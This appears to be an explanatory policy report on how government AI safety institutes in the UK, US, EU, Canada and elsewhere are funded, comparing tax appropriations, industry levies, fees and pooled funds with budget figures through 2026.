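# How Government AI Safety Monitoring Is Funded, and How Openly

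## What government AI monitors do and how money reaches them

Government AI monitors are public organizations that measure what advanced AI systems can do, track the risks, and report to officials and, to varying degrees, the public. The UK and the US announced the first two in November 2023. Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea, Australia and the European Union have since set up bodies that do similar work. Most test and advise, and the EU's also enforces law. Taxpayers supply most of the money, but the monitors also rely on AI companies for access to models before release, which money alone cannot secure. People disagree about whether this arrangement is good. Some want developers, the companies that train advanced models, to pay for the monitoring. Others see a role for donors, or would prefer a separate fund that neither government nor industry controls.

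### The 2021 proposal

Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark argued for public monitoring in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), two years before the first of these bodies opened. Whittlestone was a researcher at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Clark worked at the AI developer Anthropic. They noted that governments use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic data to plan roads, but had nothing comparable for AI. Officials learned about AI by calling experts together, which was slow and haphazard, even though researchers were already producing benchmarks, datasets and papers that a government could collect.

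Whittlestone and Clark used "measurement" to mean gathering information that reduces uncertainty, such as how well a system performs a task. They used "monitoring" to mean repeating a measurement over time so that officials notice changes. Their main example was facial recognition. In 2018 an academic project called Gender Shades tested commercial systems from IBM, Microsoft and others and found that they worked unevenly across genders and skin types. The next year the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, evaluated more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found significant demographic disparities. Whittlestone and Clark classed both exercises as periodic audits. They wanted a continuous stream of such results, partly because companies keep updating their systems with new data and a test result describes only the version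 tested.

A government can fund a one-time measurement as a project with an end date, but monitoring needs money every year to retain staff, maintain tools, and run new tests when products change.

Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to do the core of the work themselves, so that officials would set the questions, build technical skill, keep reusable tools and depend less on outsiders. Universities and companies could still do parts of the job under contract, as long as government set the objectives and kept the shared datasets and search tools. Without such investment, they predicted, the private sector would probably fill the gap by funding measurement schemes that served narrow commercial interests. They gave no example of this happening, and based the forecast on a more general worry that industry would end up evaluating itself.

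Clark worked for an AI developer but warned against monitoring that private companies pay for, so the warning hardly looks self-serving. But the proposal also asked little of developers. In a footnote, Whittlestone and Clark limited governments to what an ordinary customer could find out and said they were not seeking privileged access to companies' intellectual property, although elsewhere they allowed that security work might involve some confidential sharing.

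The bigger omission is cost. The paper's implementation section recommends starting with small pilot projects that answer a clear policy need, and describes options ranging from extra money for existing teams to an entirely new department, but it gives no estimate for any of them. A finance ministry official persuaded by the paper would still not know how much to spend.

### The bodies that exist now

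The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a research organization within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading models before and after release, funds outside research and advises policymakers. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper for the institute, said that it was not a regulator, would not label any system "safe" and would take no responsibility for a company's decision to release one.

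Its American counterpart is part of NIST and has changed its name twice. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, as announced in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), so the new name does not narrow the center's subject. NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, first lists the center's role as industry's main point of contact in the US government. The center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, such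 as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models and is tasked with guarding American technology against burdensome regulation abroad. It writes guidance for other evaluators as well. In November 2026 it opened a draft for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "uplift" means the extra ability a person gains from using AI.

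The European AI Office combines monitoring with enforcement. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and has more than 125 staff, including technologists, lawyers and economists, according to the Commission's *European AI Office*. Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, it can evaluate general-purpose models, demand information from their providers and apply sanctions. It began enforcing the rules for those models on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The lawyer Andreas Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests three weeks later.

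Canada's institute is part of the federal industry department and works through two research partners, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) reports that Japan set up its institute in February 2024 under the government's Council for Science, Technology and Innovation, and that Singapore gave the role to an existing body, the Digital Trust Centre. It also found that the British, American and Japanese institutes were all technical government bodies with a clear safety mandate and no regulatory powers. South Korea opened an institute in November 2024 inside a state-funded laboratory, the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute. Australia's AI Safety Institute, the newest of the group, is part of the industry department.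 It analyzes and tests new models and helps existing regulators deal with the harms they encounter. It became operational on 2 June 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption*.

### From a budget vote to a finished test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is funded through the government's science department. The Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, agrees spending limits with each department for several years ahead. Parliament then votes each year on the science department's total, and the department decides how much of it the institute receives. The government promised in 2023 to keep annual funding at the 2024–25 level until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed that much public money. The institute now puts its funding at £66 million a year and cites long-term commitments, but a later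 government could still cut the sum.

The institute spends part of its budget on staff. It employs more than 100 technical staff, with backgrounds in industry, universities and nonprofit laboratories, as well as policy and operations teams. Another part of the budget goes to outside researchers as grants. The institute also has priority access to public supercomputers that the government built for AI researchers generally. Most of the cost of those machines falls outside the institute's budget, so the budget understates the resources available to it.

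The test also needs a model, and the institute depends on the developer for access to an unreleased one. This is in-kind support, which means help other than money, such as computing time, free access to a model, or staff on loan. According to the founding paper, leading companies had already pledged priority access to their systems, ministers hoped to extend that pledge to the new institute, and officials were working on arrangements for companies to second employees to it.

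Once the institute has staff, computing and a model, researchers write tasks that test for a particular danger, such as whether the model can help with a cyberattack. They run the model on these tasks with software such as Inspect, which the institute developed and gives away. They may also try to break the model's safeguards, as a determined criminal would. The institute shares the results with policymakers and companies, and publishes some of them.

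The government can therefore stop a pre-release test by withholding money, or the developer can stop it by withholding the model. Only the government's decision would appear in a budget. Under the 2021 proposal, officials would have tested what any customer could buy, so a developer could have refused them only by refusing its customers too. Today's monitors see models earlier and more closely than Whittlestone and Clark envisaged, but in exchange they depend on developers' cooperation. The EU AI Office depends on it less because it can legally demand information.

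In the United States, the president proposes a budget, but Congress decides how much to spend, using two kinds of law. An authorization sets up a program and states how much the government may spend on it, but doesn't provide the money. An appropriation lets an agency spend a stated sum, usually for one year. Congress can therefore authorize a large AI testing program and never fund it. An agency can also start work that no dedicated law describes, using money that Congress appropriated for the agency's general purposes.

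Several parties can withhold the money or redirect it. Congress can leave it out of the appropriation, and the president can veto the bill. Once the money arrives, the department that runs the program has considerable control over the program's purpose. In 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce renamed the US institute and gave it a new mission through an announcement by the secretary, without a vote in Congress.

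Canada relies more on passing money to other organizations. A Government of Canada *Question Period Note*, a briefing for ministers facing questions in Parliament, describes two channels. The industry department funds investigator-led research through a contribution agreement with CIFAR, a Canadian research organization that funds experts in Canada and elsewhere. CIFAR received C$27 million under this agreement. The department funds government-directed projects through a memorandum of understanding with the National Research Council, a federal agency with its own laboratories. Scientists have more room to choose their subjects in the CIFAR stream than at the National Research Council, which works on what the government has asked for.

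### Four sources of money

The money in all of these examples comes from general taxation, which also pays for schools and armies. Taxpayers cannot withdraw their share because a test went badly for them, but politicians can cut the funding, and a monitoring body has to compete with every other claim on the budget.

Charges on developers are the main alternative, and they take two forms. A fee is a charge for a specific service, such as reviewing one company's model. A levy is a compulsory charge on a whole class of companies to cover the cost of overseeing them, whether or not anyone tests their models that year. If two developers each release a model and only one submits its model for review, only that developer pays a fee, but both pay a levy. Fee income depends on the number of reviews, and where testing is voluntary, a fee gives developers a reason not to submit their models. A levy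 avoids that problem, but it needs a law that compels payment and a definition of which companies belong to the class. Companies near the boundary will have good reason to contest that definition.

Foundations and wealthy individuals can also give money to a public monitor or, more simply, to an independent group that works alongside one. In-kind support from companies is similar, since the giver decides what to offer and when to stop. It already plays a large part in pre-release testing, even at bodies whose cash comes entirely from the state.

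A pooled fund collects money from many payers, which might be developers, governments, foundations or a mixture, and an administrator decides how to spend it. This means no company chooses or directly pays the people who test its products. But if the largest contributors control who is appointed administrator, they regain much of the influence that the fund was supposed to remove.

### Three tests for any source of money

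Whether a monitor has enough money depends on its workload, which grows as developers release more models and as the models become harder to examine. Comparing one monitor's budget with another's gives only a rough guide. ABC News put CAISSI's allocation at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, but that gap alone does not show whether the American body has too little or the British one has more than it needs. In-kind support makes the comparison harder still, because two bodies with equal budgets can have very unequal access to computing and models.

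The stability of a monitor's funding matters separately from its size. A monitor that receives a large sum for one year can buy equipment and commission studies, but it will struggle to hire specialists who have secure, better-paid offers elsewhere, and it cannot promise to repeat its measurements the next year. Australia has tried to address this in its budget. The Parliament of Australia's *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR* shows four years of funding for the new institute, followed by a yearly sum with no end date. Britain initially promised funding for a longer period, but on the condition that its institute keep proving its need. Both arrangements are steadier than an appropriation that Congress must renew each year, or fees that fall when developers submit fewer models.

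The hardest test to apply is whether the payer can influence the findings. A payer can order a paragraph deleted, but it can also choose which risks the monitor studies, appoint a sympathetic director, delay publication, or hint that next year's money is uncertain. When such pressure leads an overseer to serve the interests of those it oversees, the result is usually called capture. Araujo and colleagues recorded the concern that the first institutes' relationship with industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality. This concern applies even if industry pays them nothing, because a developer that can cut off access has leverage over a monitor funded entirely by taxes. Governments also have their own interests. Two former officials told reporters in 2026 that CAISSI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

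The tests can conflict. Guaranteed funding for ten years would protect a monitor from a minister who disliked its results, but also from a parliament with good reason to think its work was poor. A levy on the largest developers could raise more than a government is willing to spend, but the monitor's income would then depend on how well the companies it examines are doing.

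## The case for paying from general taxation

General taxation already pays for most AI monitoring, and its supporters want to keep and expand this arrangement. They argue that if a government laboratory discovers that a new model can help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, the warning protects the developer's customers and people who have never used AI, whether or not they helped pay for the test. Economists call this a public good because one person's benefit leaves no less for anyone else and there is no practical way to exclude those who don't pay. Everyone then has a reason to wait for somebody else to pay, so a monitor that relied on willing buyers would do too little testing. Taxes avoid this problem because nobody can opt out.

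The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants a bigger budget for the US center, argues that government needs a team able to "produce answers the market won't". Its examples include whether foreign models contain backdoors that make them unsafe for power grids and other critical infrastructure, and how far Chinese developers lag behind American ones. A customer seems unlikely to pay for either answer and then share it. Developers know a lot about their own models, but competition gives them a reason to keep it secret.

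The think tank also points to what happened in 2026 after Anthropic released Claude Mythos and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, two models that were much better at carrying out cyberattacks. The White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the agency that defends the country's critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos. A better-funded monitor might have warned officials earlier. The agency's lack of access is weaker evidence for more funding, since a larger budget would not by itself have obtained the model.

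Somebody also has to decide how much of this knowledge is enough, and there is no market price to guide them. Supporters of tax funding want people who answer to voters to decide. The public cannot vote out a foundation's trustees or a developer's executives, though they may choose more wisely. A legislature can compare AI testing with other services, such as weather forecasting or policing, debate it in public and revise its decision the next year.

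General taxation also helps keep a monitor independent, because a monitor that takes no money from the companies it tests doesn't risk losing income from them when it publishes an unwelcome result. In a letter to the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organizations asked for more money for NIST and its AI center, arguing in part that NIST had been a trusted and impartial source of technical standards for over a century. The signatories included universities and AI safety groups, as well as the software company Workday and a software industry association. Companies also have a financial reason to favor this arrangement, since taxpayers cover the cost.

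The argument that tax funding makes testers independent applies to money but not to access to unreleased models, which developers still control. The fact that everyone benefits from safety testing also doesn't prove that everyone should pay for it. Everyone benefits from clean rivers, but many governments charge the factories that pollute them. Tax funding can offer a payer with no product under test and a public process for setting the amount. The American budget is the easiest place to judge how well that process works, because Congress and the president have disagreed publicly.

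### How Congress arrived at $10 million

For fiscal year 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026, the administration first proposed cutting NIST's research and standards work by $150 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the final bill. The figures in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* imply a smaller cut, about $100 million, to NIST's main research account. Congress rejected the cut, and negotiators for the two chambers published a compromise on 5 January 2026. The House passed it by 397 votes to 28 on 8 January, and the Senate by 82 to 15 on 15 January. The White House had come to support the deal by then, and the president signed it on 23 January (Congressional Research Service, *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*, 2026), almost four months into the fiscal year.

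NIST received $1.85 billion, up from $1.16 billion, but most of the increase was earmarks, meaning money for outside projects that members of Congress had picked. *NIST Budget Update*, by two senior NIST officials (Gates and Szakal, 2026), puts the earmarks at $663 million. There had been none the year before. Without them, NIST's budget rose by only $27 million, and the money for its own laboratories fell from $857 million to $844 million.

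Congress put its instructions on AI in the joint explanatory statement, a document that accompanies the bill and sets out how agencies should divide the money. NIST was to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement science, with "up to" $10 million of that for CAISI, the center's name at the time. The center therefore had a maximum but no guaranteed minimum. NIST could have spent $60 million on AI, including only $4 million on CAISI, and still followed both instructions, whereas giving CAISI $20 million would have exceeded the limit.

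The instructions carried some force because the 2026 act directed agencies to follow the explanatory statement and to get the appropriations committees' approval before moving money away from a program it listed. Agencies also had 45 days to submit a spending plan, so NIST's would have been due in early March. In a presentation dated 16 June, Gates and Szakal showed the plan as under review within the executive branch.

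CAISI's $10 million equaled what the center had received in each of the two previous fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Center for AI Policy had already objected, in *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024), that the US had announced less money for its institute than the UK, the EU, Canada and Singapore had for theirs. The US budget has stayed small and barely changed, while the models being tested have changed enormously.

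The center's only other public money was a $10 million loan, spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund that usually pays for upgrades to agencies' computer systems. The loan predates the center's change of mission in June 2025 and had the narrower purpose of funding tools and tests to help federal agencies adopt AI securely. The Institute for Progress assigns half of the loan to each year. By that count, the loan supplied a third of the center's roughly $15 million for 2026, and it made no provision for 2027.

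### The 2027 request and the stopgap

The administration asked for much more for fiscal 2027. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a July hearing, puts the request at $27 million, an existing base of $11 million plus an increase of $16 million. Gates and Szakal give $28 million, apparently because they included just under $1 million of adjustments that the committee's staff listed separately. The new money would go to evaluating American and foreign systems and publishing evaluations of leading models, and NIST would add 34 positions for AI work. The request is close to the low end of what outside analysts think the center needs.

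The House and Senate have each drafted a bill, but neither has become law. The House version, which the Appropriations Committee reported on 15 May 2026, would give NIST $1.3 billion in total but slightly less for the laboratories than the president had requested. The NIST paragraphs in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026) contain no figure for the center. Congress usually settles amounts this small in the reports that accompany its bills.

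The Senate did not post a text until 12 November, six weeks into the new fiscal year. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of that text, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and includes AI among several fields the money should support, again without a sum for the center. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) marked the text itself as a draft to be used to prepare for a committee vote.

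Congress has not passed a 2027 appropriation for NIST, but has passed a continuing resolution, a temporary law that keeps agencies running at existing funding levels. The House cleared it on 1 September, as Smith (2026) reported in *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*, and it was to last until 11 December. In late November, few expected Congress to finish the annual bills in time, according to Trapnell (2026) in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*. The White House had reportedly suggested another extension to 31 March, while some Democrats preferred February. The House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open* (2026) set out a new proposal on 8 December. It would fund Congress's own operations, military construction and veterans for the full year, but keep NIST on temporary funding.

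A continuing resolution extends the center's $10 million appropriation but does not renew the modernization loan. Unless NIST has made up the difference, the center began 2027 with about a third less money than it had in 2026, even though the president and several members of Congress from both parties were saying it should have more. Continuing resolutions also usually bar agencies from starting new activities, so the proposed expansion has to wait. Congress can make exceptions, and Trapnell reports that the White House has asked for some, including for missile defense and fighting wildfires.

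### Bills to put the center into law

The center has no basis in statute, and several members of Congress want to give it one. The bill that is furthest along is H.R. 9363, from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Its published text, the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032. It would require a yearly report to Congress that includes the center's budget, and let the Commerce Department hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal pay rules, at salaries up to the vice president's. It would not give the center power to regulate.

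The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026, but few people seemed satisfied with the $20 million. Obernolte called the figure in his own bill insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, favored an increase but worried that it could endanger the bill's later progress. Obernolte withdrew the amendment, conceding that it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required". Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported it. In July Obernolte told Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, that the center would probably need close to $100 million a year. Kratsios agreed that it could use more resources but did not commit to a number.

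A bill can authorize money for a different period than the program it creates would last. The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, proposed a six-year center but authorized $10 million for only the first year. Obernolte's bill has a smaller mismatch. Its provisions expire five years after enactment, so if it became law in early 2027, its center would lose its legal basis partway through the last year for which the bill authorizes money.

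None of these sums would reach the center without a second law appropriating the money. If Congress enacted Obernolte's bill with the $100 million amendment and then passed an appropriation on the 2026 pattern, the center would get up to $10 million. The remaining $90 million would only indicate what Congress was willing to consider, and the center could not hire anyone with it. Lieu's draft makes this condition explicit by directing NIST to establish the center "subject to the availability of appropriations".

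The reverse has already happened. For three years Congress has funded a center that no authorization describes, and the center has used the money to hire staff and test models.

Obernolte's bill would still help the center. A Commerce secretary can rename or redirect an office that exists only by the department's decision, but would have to work within duties set by statute. An authorized figure also gives the center's supporters a number to cite when appropriators meet, though a low number may become the accepted level of funding. If the $20 million had been authorized as a settled judgment of what the center needs, appropriators could have treated the administration's $27 million request as excessive.

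### What a longer settlement changes

The obvious objection to the American process is that nobody at the center can know in September how much money it will have in October. Kratsios told the July hearing that government already struggles to recruit testing experts, who can earn more in the private sector. Uncertain funding makes recruiting them even harder, because a post may not exist the next year.

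The main reply comes from Britain, where the government gave an initial £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute. UK AISI now reports receiving £66 million a year from the science department. The Treasury's 2025 spending review set the department's limits for day-to-day spending up to the financial year 2028–29 and for investment up to 2029–30, so the department knows roughly what it will have and can plan the institute's budget. Parliament still votes on the money each year, but a British government normally has a majority in the House of Commons and almost never loses such a vote.

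The department, not the institute, holds this guarantee. If a minister decides halfway through the period that semiconductors or space research matter more, the department can usually move money between its programs without a separate parliamentary vote on the institute. American appropriations are slower and more erratic partly because two branches of government have to agree, but that requirement protected NIST in January 2026, when Congress refused a cut the president wanted. A British science minister who wanted to shrink UK AISI would face much less formal resistance. So a multi-year settlement mostly protects a monitor from delay, and only somewhat from a government that has turned against it.

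The figures below are the most recent official ones for three national bodies. The American and British figures each cover the whole body, but the Canadian one covers only the research that CIFAR, the institute's partner, manages.

| Body | Period | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US center (now CAISSI) | October 2025 to September 2026 | Up to US$10 million | Appropriated |
| US center, modernization loan | Fiscal years 2025 and 2026 together | US$10 million | Temporary loan |
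| US center | October 2026 to September 2027 | US$27 million | Requested, not enacted |
| UK AISI | Each year | £66 million | Current funding, paid through the science department |
| Canadian institute, CIFAR research stream | Total under one agreement | C$27 million | Contribution agreement with the industry department |

The United States could make its funding steadier without copying Britain. Congress already votes money for veterans' medical care a year in advance, and could do the same for AI testing. NIST's research money is appropriated annually, but the House's 2027 bill provides it "to remain available until expended", so NIST could keep whatever it has not spent by the end of September. A center funded this way could save some money to pay its staff when a budget is late. With only $10 million a year, though, it would have to do less testing now to build a reserve.

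### Competition for the same money

The center competes for tax money with the FBI, the Census Bureau and NASA, which are funded through the same annual spending bill as NIST. In 2026 the center received about $10 million of that bill's $78 billion. A program this small can survive because other programs don't need its money. It can also go years without an increase because few legislators have a reason to think about it.

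Competition for money is more direct within NIST. The administration's 2027 request would cut the laboratories' funding by $115 million, to $729 million, while raising spending on AI work from $56 million to $73 million. Quantum research would lose $28 million and biotechnology $19 million. The request would also end a $175 million program that helps small manufacturers. AI testing fared well because it was a presidential priority in 2026, but the cuts to other research suggest that this would offer little protection if priorities changed.

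Defenders of tax funding reply that agencies can adjust between one budget and the next. The Institute for Progress lists several ways to do this, including having NIST's leaders shift money from other laboratory work. It estimates that about 70 percent of the main research account is flexible. Raising the center from $10 million to the requested $27 million would take around 2 percent of what the laboratories received in 2026. NIST therefore has the money, but permission to move it is harder to get. Earmarks made up almost a third of the research account in 2026, and NIST's leaders cannot spend those on the center. The center also had a funding ceiling, and the appropriations committees expected agencies to consult them before rearranging programs. A transfer within NIST also lasts only as long as the director who makes it continues to support it.

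The Commerce Department's Non-Recurring Expenses Fund typically supplies tens of millions of dollars a year for one-time costs. It would suit buying computing equipment or building a new set of tests, but it would be a poor fit for salaries, because the center would have to find the same money again a year later. Other agencies can lend employees temporarily, which saves the center their pay but leaves their home agencies short of the same scarce skills. The think tank also favors a NIST Foundation that could take private gifts, though that would move away from taxpayer funding.

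Other agencies could also buy the center's work under the Economy Act, which lets one federal agency pay another for services. The Department of Homeland Security might pay the center to test whether a model it planned to use would leak sensitive data. The money would still be public, no developer would pay for its own test, and an agency that spends its own budget on an evaluation probably wants the answer. But the customers depend on annual appropriations too, so a late budget would disrupt both the center's sales and its own funding. The Institute for Progress judges that purchases and borrowed staff would not be enough even for a minimal version of the center. They would also pull its work toward questions that a particular agency needs answered this year, but much of the case for public monitoring rests on measurements that no single customer would order.

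## The case for charging AI companies

Supporters of charging AI companies extend the reasoning behind pollution charges to argue that whoever creates a risk should pay to have it measured. A developer earns money by releasing a powerful model, but if criminals use it to attack a hospital's computers, most of the people harmed will never have bought anything from the developer. When taxpayers fund the testing, they cover part of the developer's cost of doing business.

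Economists call harm of this kind a spillover cost. The British economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing activities according to their spillover costs, to give companies a reason to cause less harm. The Congressional Research Service's *Economics of Federal User Fees* (2019) allows that the same logic may apply to government fees. A levy that pays for monitoring fits this theory only loosely, so fairness is a better argument for it than incentives are. The levy recovers the cost of the tests, which is tiny compared with the damage a dangerous model could do, and a careful developer normally pays the same rate as a careless one. Charging more for riskier models would come closer to Pigou's idea, but each of the monitor's findings would then affect a developer's bill, giving developers a financial reason to dispute it.

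The British government has made the fairness argument about online safety, telling a parliamentary committee in September 2025 that companies providing online services, not taxpayers, should pay for their regulation. The principle had won cross-party support while Parliament was passing the Online Safety Act, according to the record on Parallel Parliament (2025). Liz Kendall, the science and technology secretary, repeated it in November 2025 in *Implementation of the Online Safety Act* (2025), a letter to the communications regulator, Ofcom. Her department has companies pay for the oversight of social media but funds UK AISI's testing of AI from general taxation. One likely reason is that Ofcom enforces legal duties, whereas UK AISI depends on developers agreeing to be tested.

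The other argument for a levy is that a monitor's income could grow with the industry instead of depending on an annual vote. This would happen if the law set a fixed rate, such as 0.1% of developers' revenue. The EU, Britain and New York have all instead set their levies to recover the regulator's costs. Growth in the industry spreads those costs over larger revenues, which makes a bigger budget easier to pay, but the regulators get more money only when they plan to spend more.

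The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, starts from a different principle in its 2008 guide to designing fees, that the people who benefit from a service should pay for it. The share of the cost that fees cover should therefore depend on how much of the benefit is private and how much is public. Drug companies, for example, pay part of the cost of reviewing their products and taxpayers pay the rest because the public benefits too, according to GAO's *Designing and Implementing Federal User Fees* (2015). By this reasoning, developers and taxpayers should both fund AI monitoring, since developers and the public both benefit when a test finds a flaw before criminals do.

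Supporters of a full levy can point to tobacco. GAO's *Federal User Fees* (2015), a study of ten charges at six agencies, reports that manufacturers and importers provided all the money for the federal center that regulates tobacco products. Their payments also covered campaigns to educate the public about the dangers of smoking. Congress was evidently willing to make an industry pay for work that mainly benefited other people. However, officials told GAO that payers often pass such charges on to their customers, so an AI levy may shift part of the cost from taxpayers to people and businesses that use AI, rather than to AI companies.

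### How a levy works

GAO judges fees by four criteria. Efficiency is whether a fee leads people to take account of the costs they create, and equity is whether it divides the burden fairly. Revenue adequacy is whether it covers the program's costs, now and as they change. Administrative burden is the work of calculating, paying and collecting the fee. Improving a fee on one criterion often makes it worse on another.

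The law first has to define who pays. If it charged every company that trains a model, the monitor could spend more on billing some of them than it collected. Eight of the ten charges that GAO studied had exemptions or lower rates for small organizations.

A levy also needs a base, the quantity that determines each company's share. Bank supervisors base their fees partly on each bank's assets. For AI, revenue is an obvious choice. It is easy to measure at a company that only sells access to models, but harder at Google, which also uses its models in its search engine. Profit reflects ability to pay but can vanish in a year of heavy investment. A count of users would give too little weight to a powerful model that only a few corporate customers rent. Computing power used in training may track capability better than any of these, but a monitor would have to rely on the developer's own records.

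Someone must then decide how much the charge should raise in total. Congress wrote the yearly totals for tobacco into law. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees American financial markets, collects a charge on securities sales that is designed to raise as much as its annual appropriation. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, sets both its own total and the rates that banks pay. An AI monitor with the comptroller's powers would not have to wait for Congress, but Congress would lose its usual chance to question the monitor's budget. The Congressional Research Service reports concerns that fees bypass regular scrutiny in this way and that fee income may vary more with the economy.

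An American agency needs legal authority both to charge fees and to spend them, or the money can accumulate unused. At the end of fiscal year 2014, the SEC had $6.6 billion it could not use because over the years it had collected more than Congress had appropriated to it. The Environmental Protection Agency had $370 million in an account for the fees it charged to test vehicles and engines. Officials told GAO that Congress had never appropriated money from the account for the testing and had paid for it out of ordinary appropriations instead. An AI levy without spending authority would leave CAISI waiting for Congress to fund it every year, as it does now, while developers' money sat in a federal account.

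Congress has also guarded against the opposite problem, that legislators will cut tax funding once fees bring in money. The Environmental Protection Agency generally cannot collect pesticide review fees unless Congress has appropriated at least a set amount for the pesticide program that year. With a similar clause for AI, a levy would add to the center's $10 million instead of replacing it.

A cap on each company's payment protects the companies but leaves the monitor with any shortfall. A reserve can help, because a fee-funded agency's costs do not fall as fast as its income. If a third of the revenue is lost, the monitor still has to pay its staff and maintain its tests. The US Patent and Trademark Office began keeping a reserve in 2010 to smooth out economic downturns. The law can let a monitor keep a surplus for this purpose, or require it to use the surplus to reduce the next year's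 bills.

Legislators can also restrict how the money is spent. GAO's *Federal User Fees* (2013) notes that narrow limits strengthen congressional control but make it harder for an agency to shift resources as needs change. A levy reserved for testing whether models can carry out cyberattacks would reassure companies about how the monitor spends their money, but the monitor couldn't use it to test whether a new model can design pathogens.

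### The EU's fee on very large platforms

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires the European Commission to supervise the largest platforms and search engines. The Commission charges the companies that run them an annual fee to cover its costs, based on each service's average number of monthly users, according to SCL's *General Court annuls European Commission’s decisions setting supervisory fees* (2025). The EU calls the charge a fee, but it is a levy because it falls on every company in the class.

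The act also caps each company's fee at 0.05% of its worldwide annual net income (Catenaa, *Meta, TikTok win EU court fight over tech fees*, 2025). A company's share of the bill depends on its user count up to that cap, so a platform with an enormous audience and no profit owes nothing. Meta and TikTok objected that the method burdened profitable companies while exempting loss-making ones. They had a point, because other companies have to cover the exempt companies' shares if the Commission is to recover its full costs. An AI developer that spent all its income on chips would pay nothing under the same rule, even if its models were dangerous.

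Meta and TikTok challenged their 2023 bills in court. On 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's decisions on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok but provisionally kept their effects, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025). Digital Policy Alert's *General Court issued ruling annulling European Commission’s decision setting TikTok's supervisory fee* reports that the court found the Commission had used the wrong legal form by establishing the method in an implementing act. The Commission can supplement an EU law with a delegated act, which the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block, or apply the law through an implementing act, which Parliament cannot veto.

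The judges found no error in the obligation to pay. They kept the annulled decisions in effect for up to 12 months after the judgments became final so the Commission could correct the method, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025). Neither company received a refund for 2023.

The sums were small for companies of this size. Meta expected to pay €11 million for 2024, and the cap limits each company's fee to 0.05% of its annual profit. The companies still sued, and the ruling came almost two years after the Commission's decisions, which *General Court annuls implementing decisions determining the supervisory fee* (de la Vega, 2025) dates to 27 November 2023. Legislators designing an AI levy could avoid this particular challenge by putting the formula in the law, but they would then have to amend the law to change the formula.

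### Ofcom's online safety fees

Britain's Online Safety Act requires Ofcom to recover the cost of regulating online safety from the industry. The government's *Guidance to the regulator about fees relating to the Online Safety Act* says the fees should cover that cost and no more, so that the system costs the Treasury nothing.

Ofcom's *Online safety fees* (2025) sets out how each company's fee is calculated. Ofcom divides the cost it has to recover by the total qualifying revenue of all the companies that must pay, then charges each company the resulting percentage of its own qualifying revenue. Qualifying revenue is what a company earns worldwide from the parts of its services that the act covers, such as those showing users' posts or search results. Companies pay if this comes to at least £250 million a year, unless they earn less than £10 million of it from UK users.

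The minister sets the threshold on Ofcom's advice. Ofcom recommended £250 million but considered anything between £200 million and £500 million appropriate, according to CMS's *Online Safety Act*. Ofcom wanted a reasonable number and range of payers without too much paperwork. The consultation had suggested that 20 to 40 companies would pay, according to Mondaq's *Online safety regime fees and penalties consultation*. More than 40 eventually notified Ofcom.

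An early estimate put the rate at 0.02% to 0.03% of qualifying revenue, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom closes initial online safety fees notification window*. A company with £1 billion in qualifying revenue would therefore pay £200,000 to £300,000. Ofcom cannot set the rate until it knows which companies are paying and how much they earned, so companies have to budget before they know their exact fee. Ofcom sent the first invoices in October 2026 and has published the names of the companies that received them.

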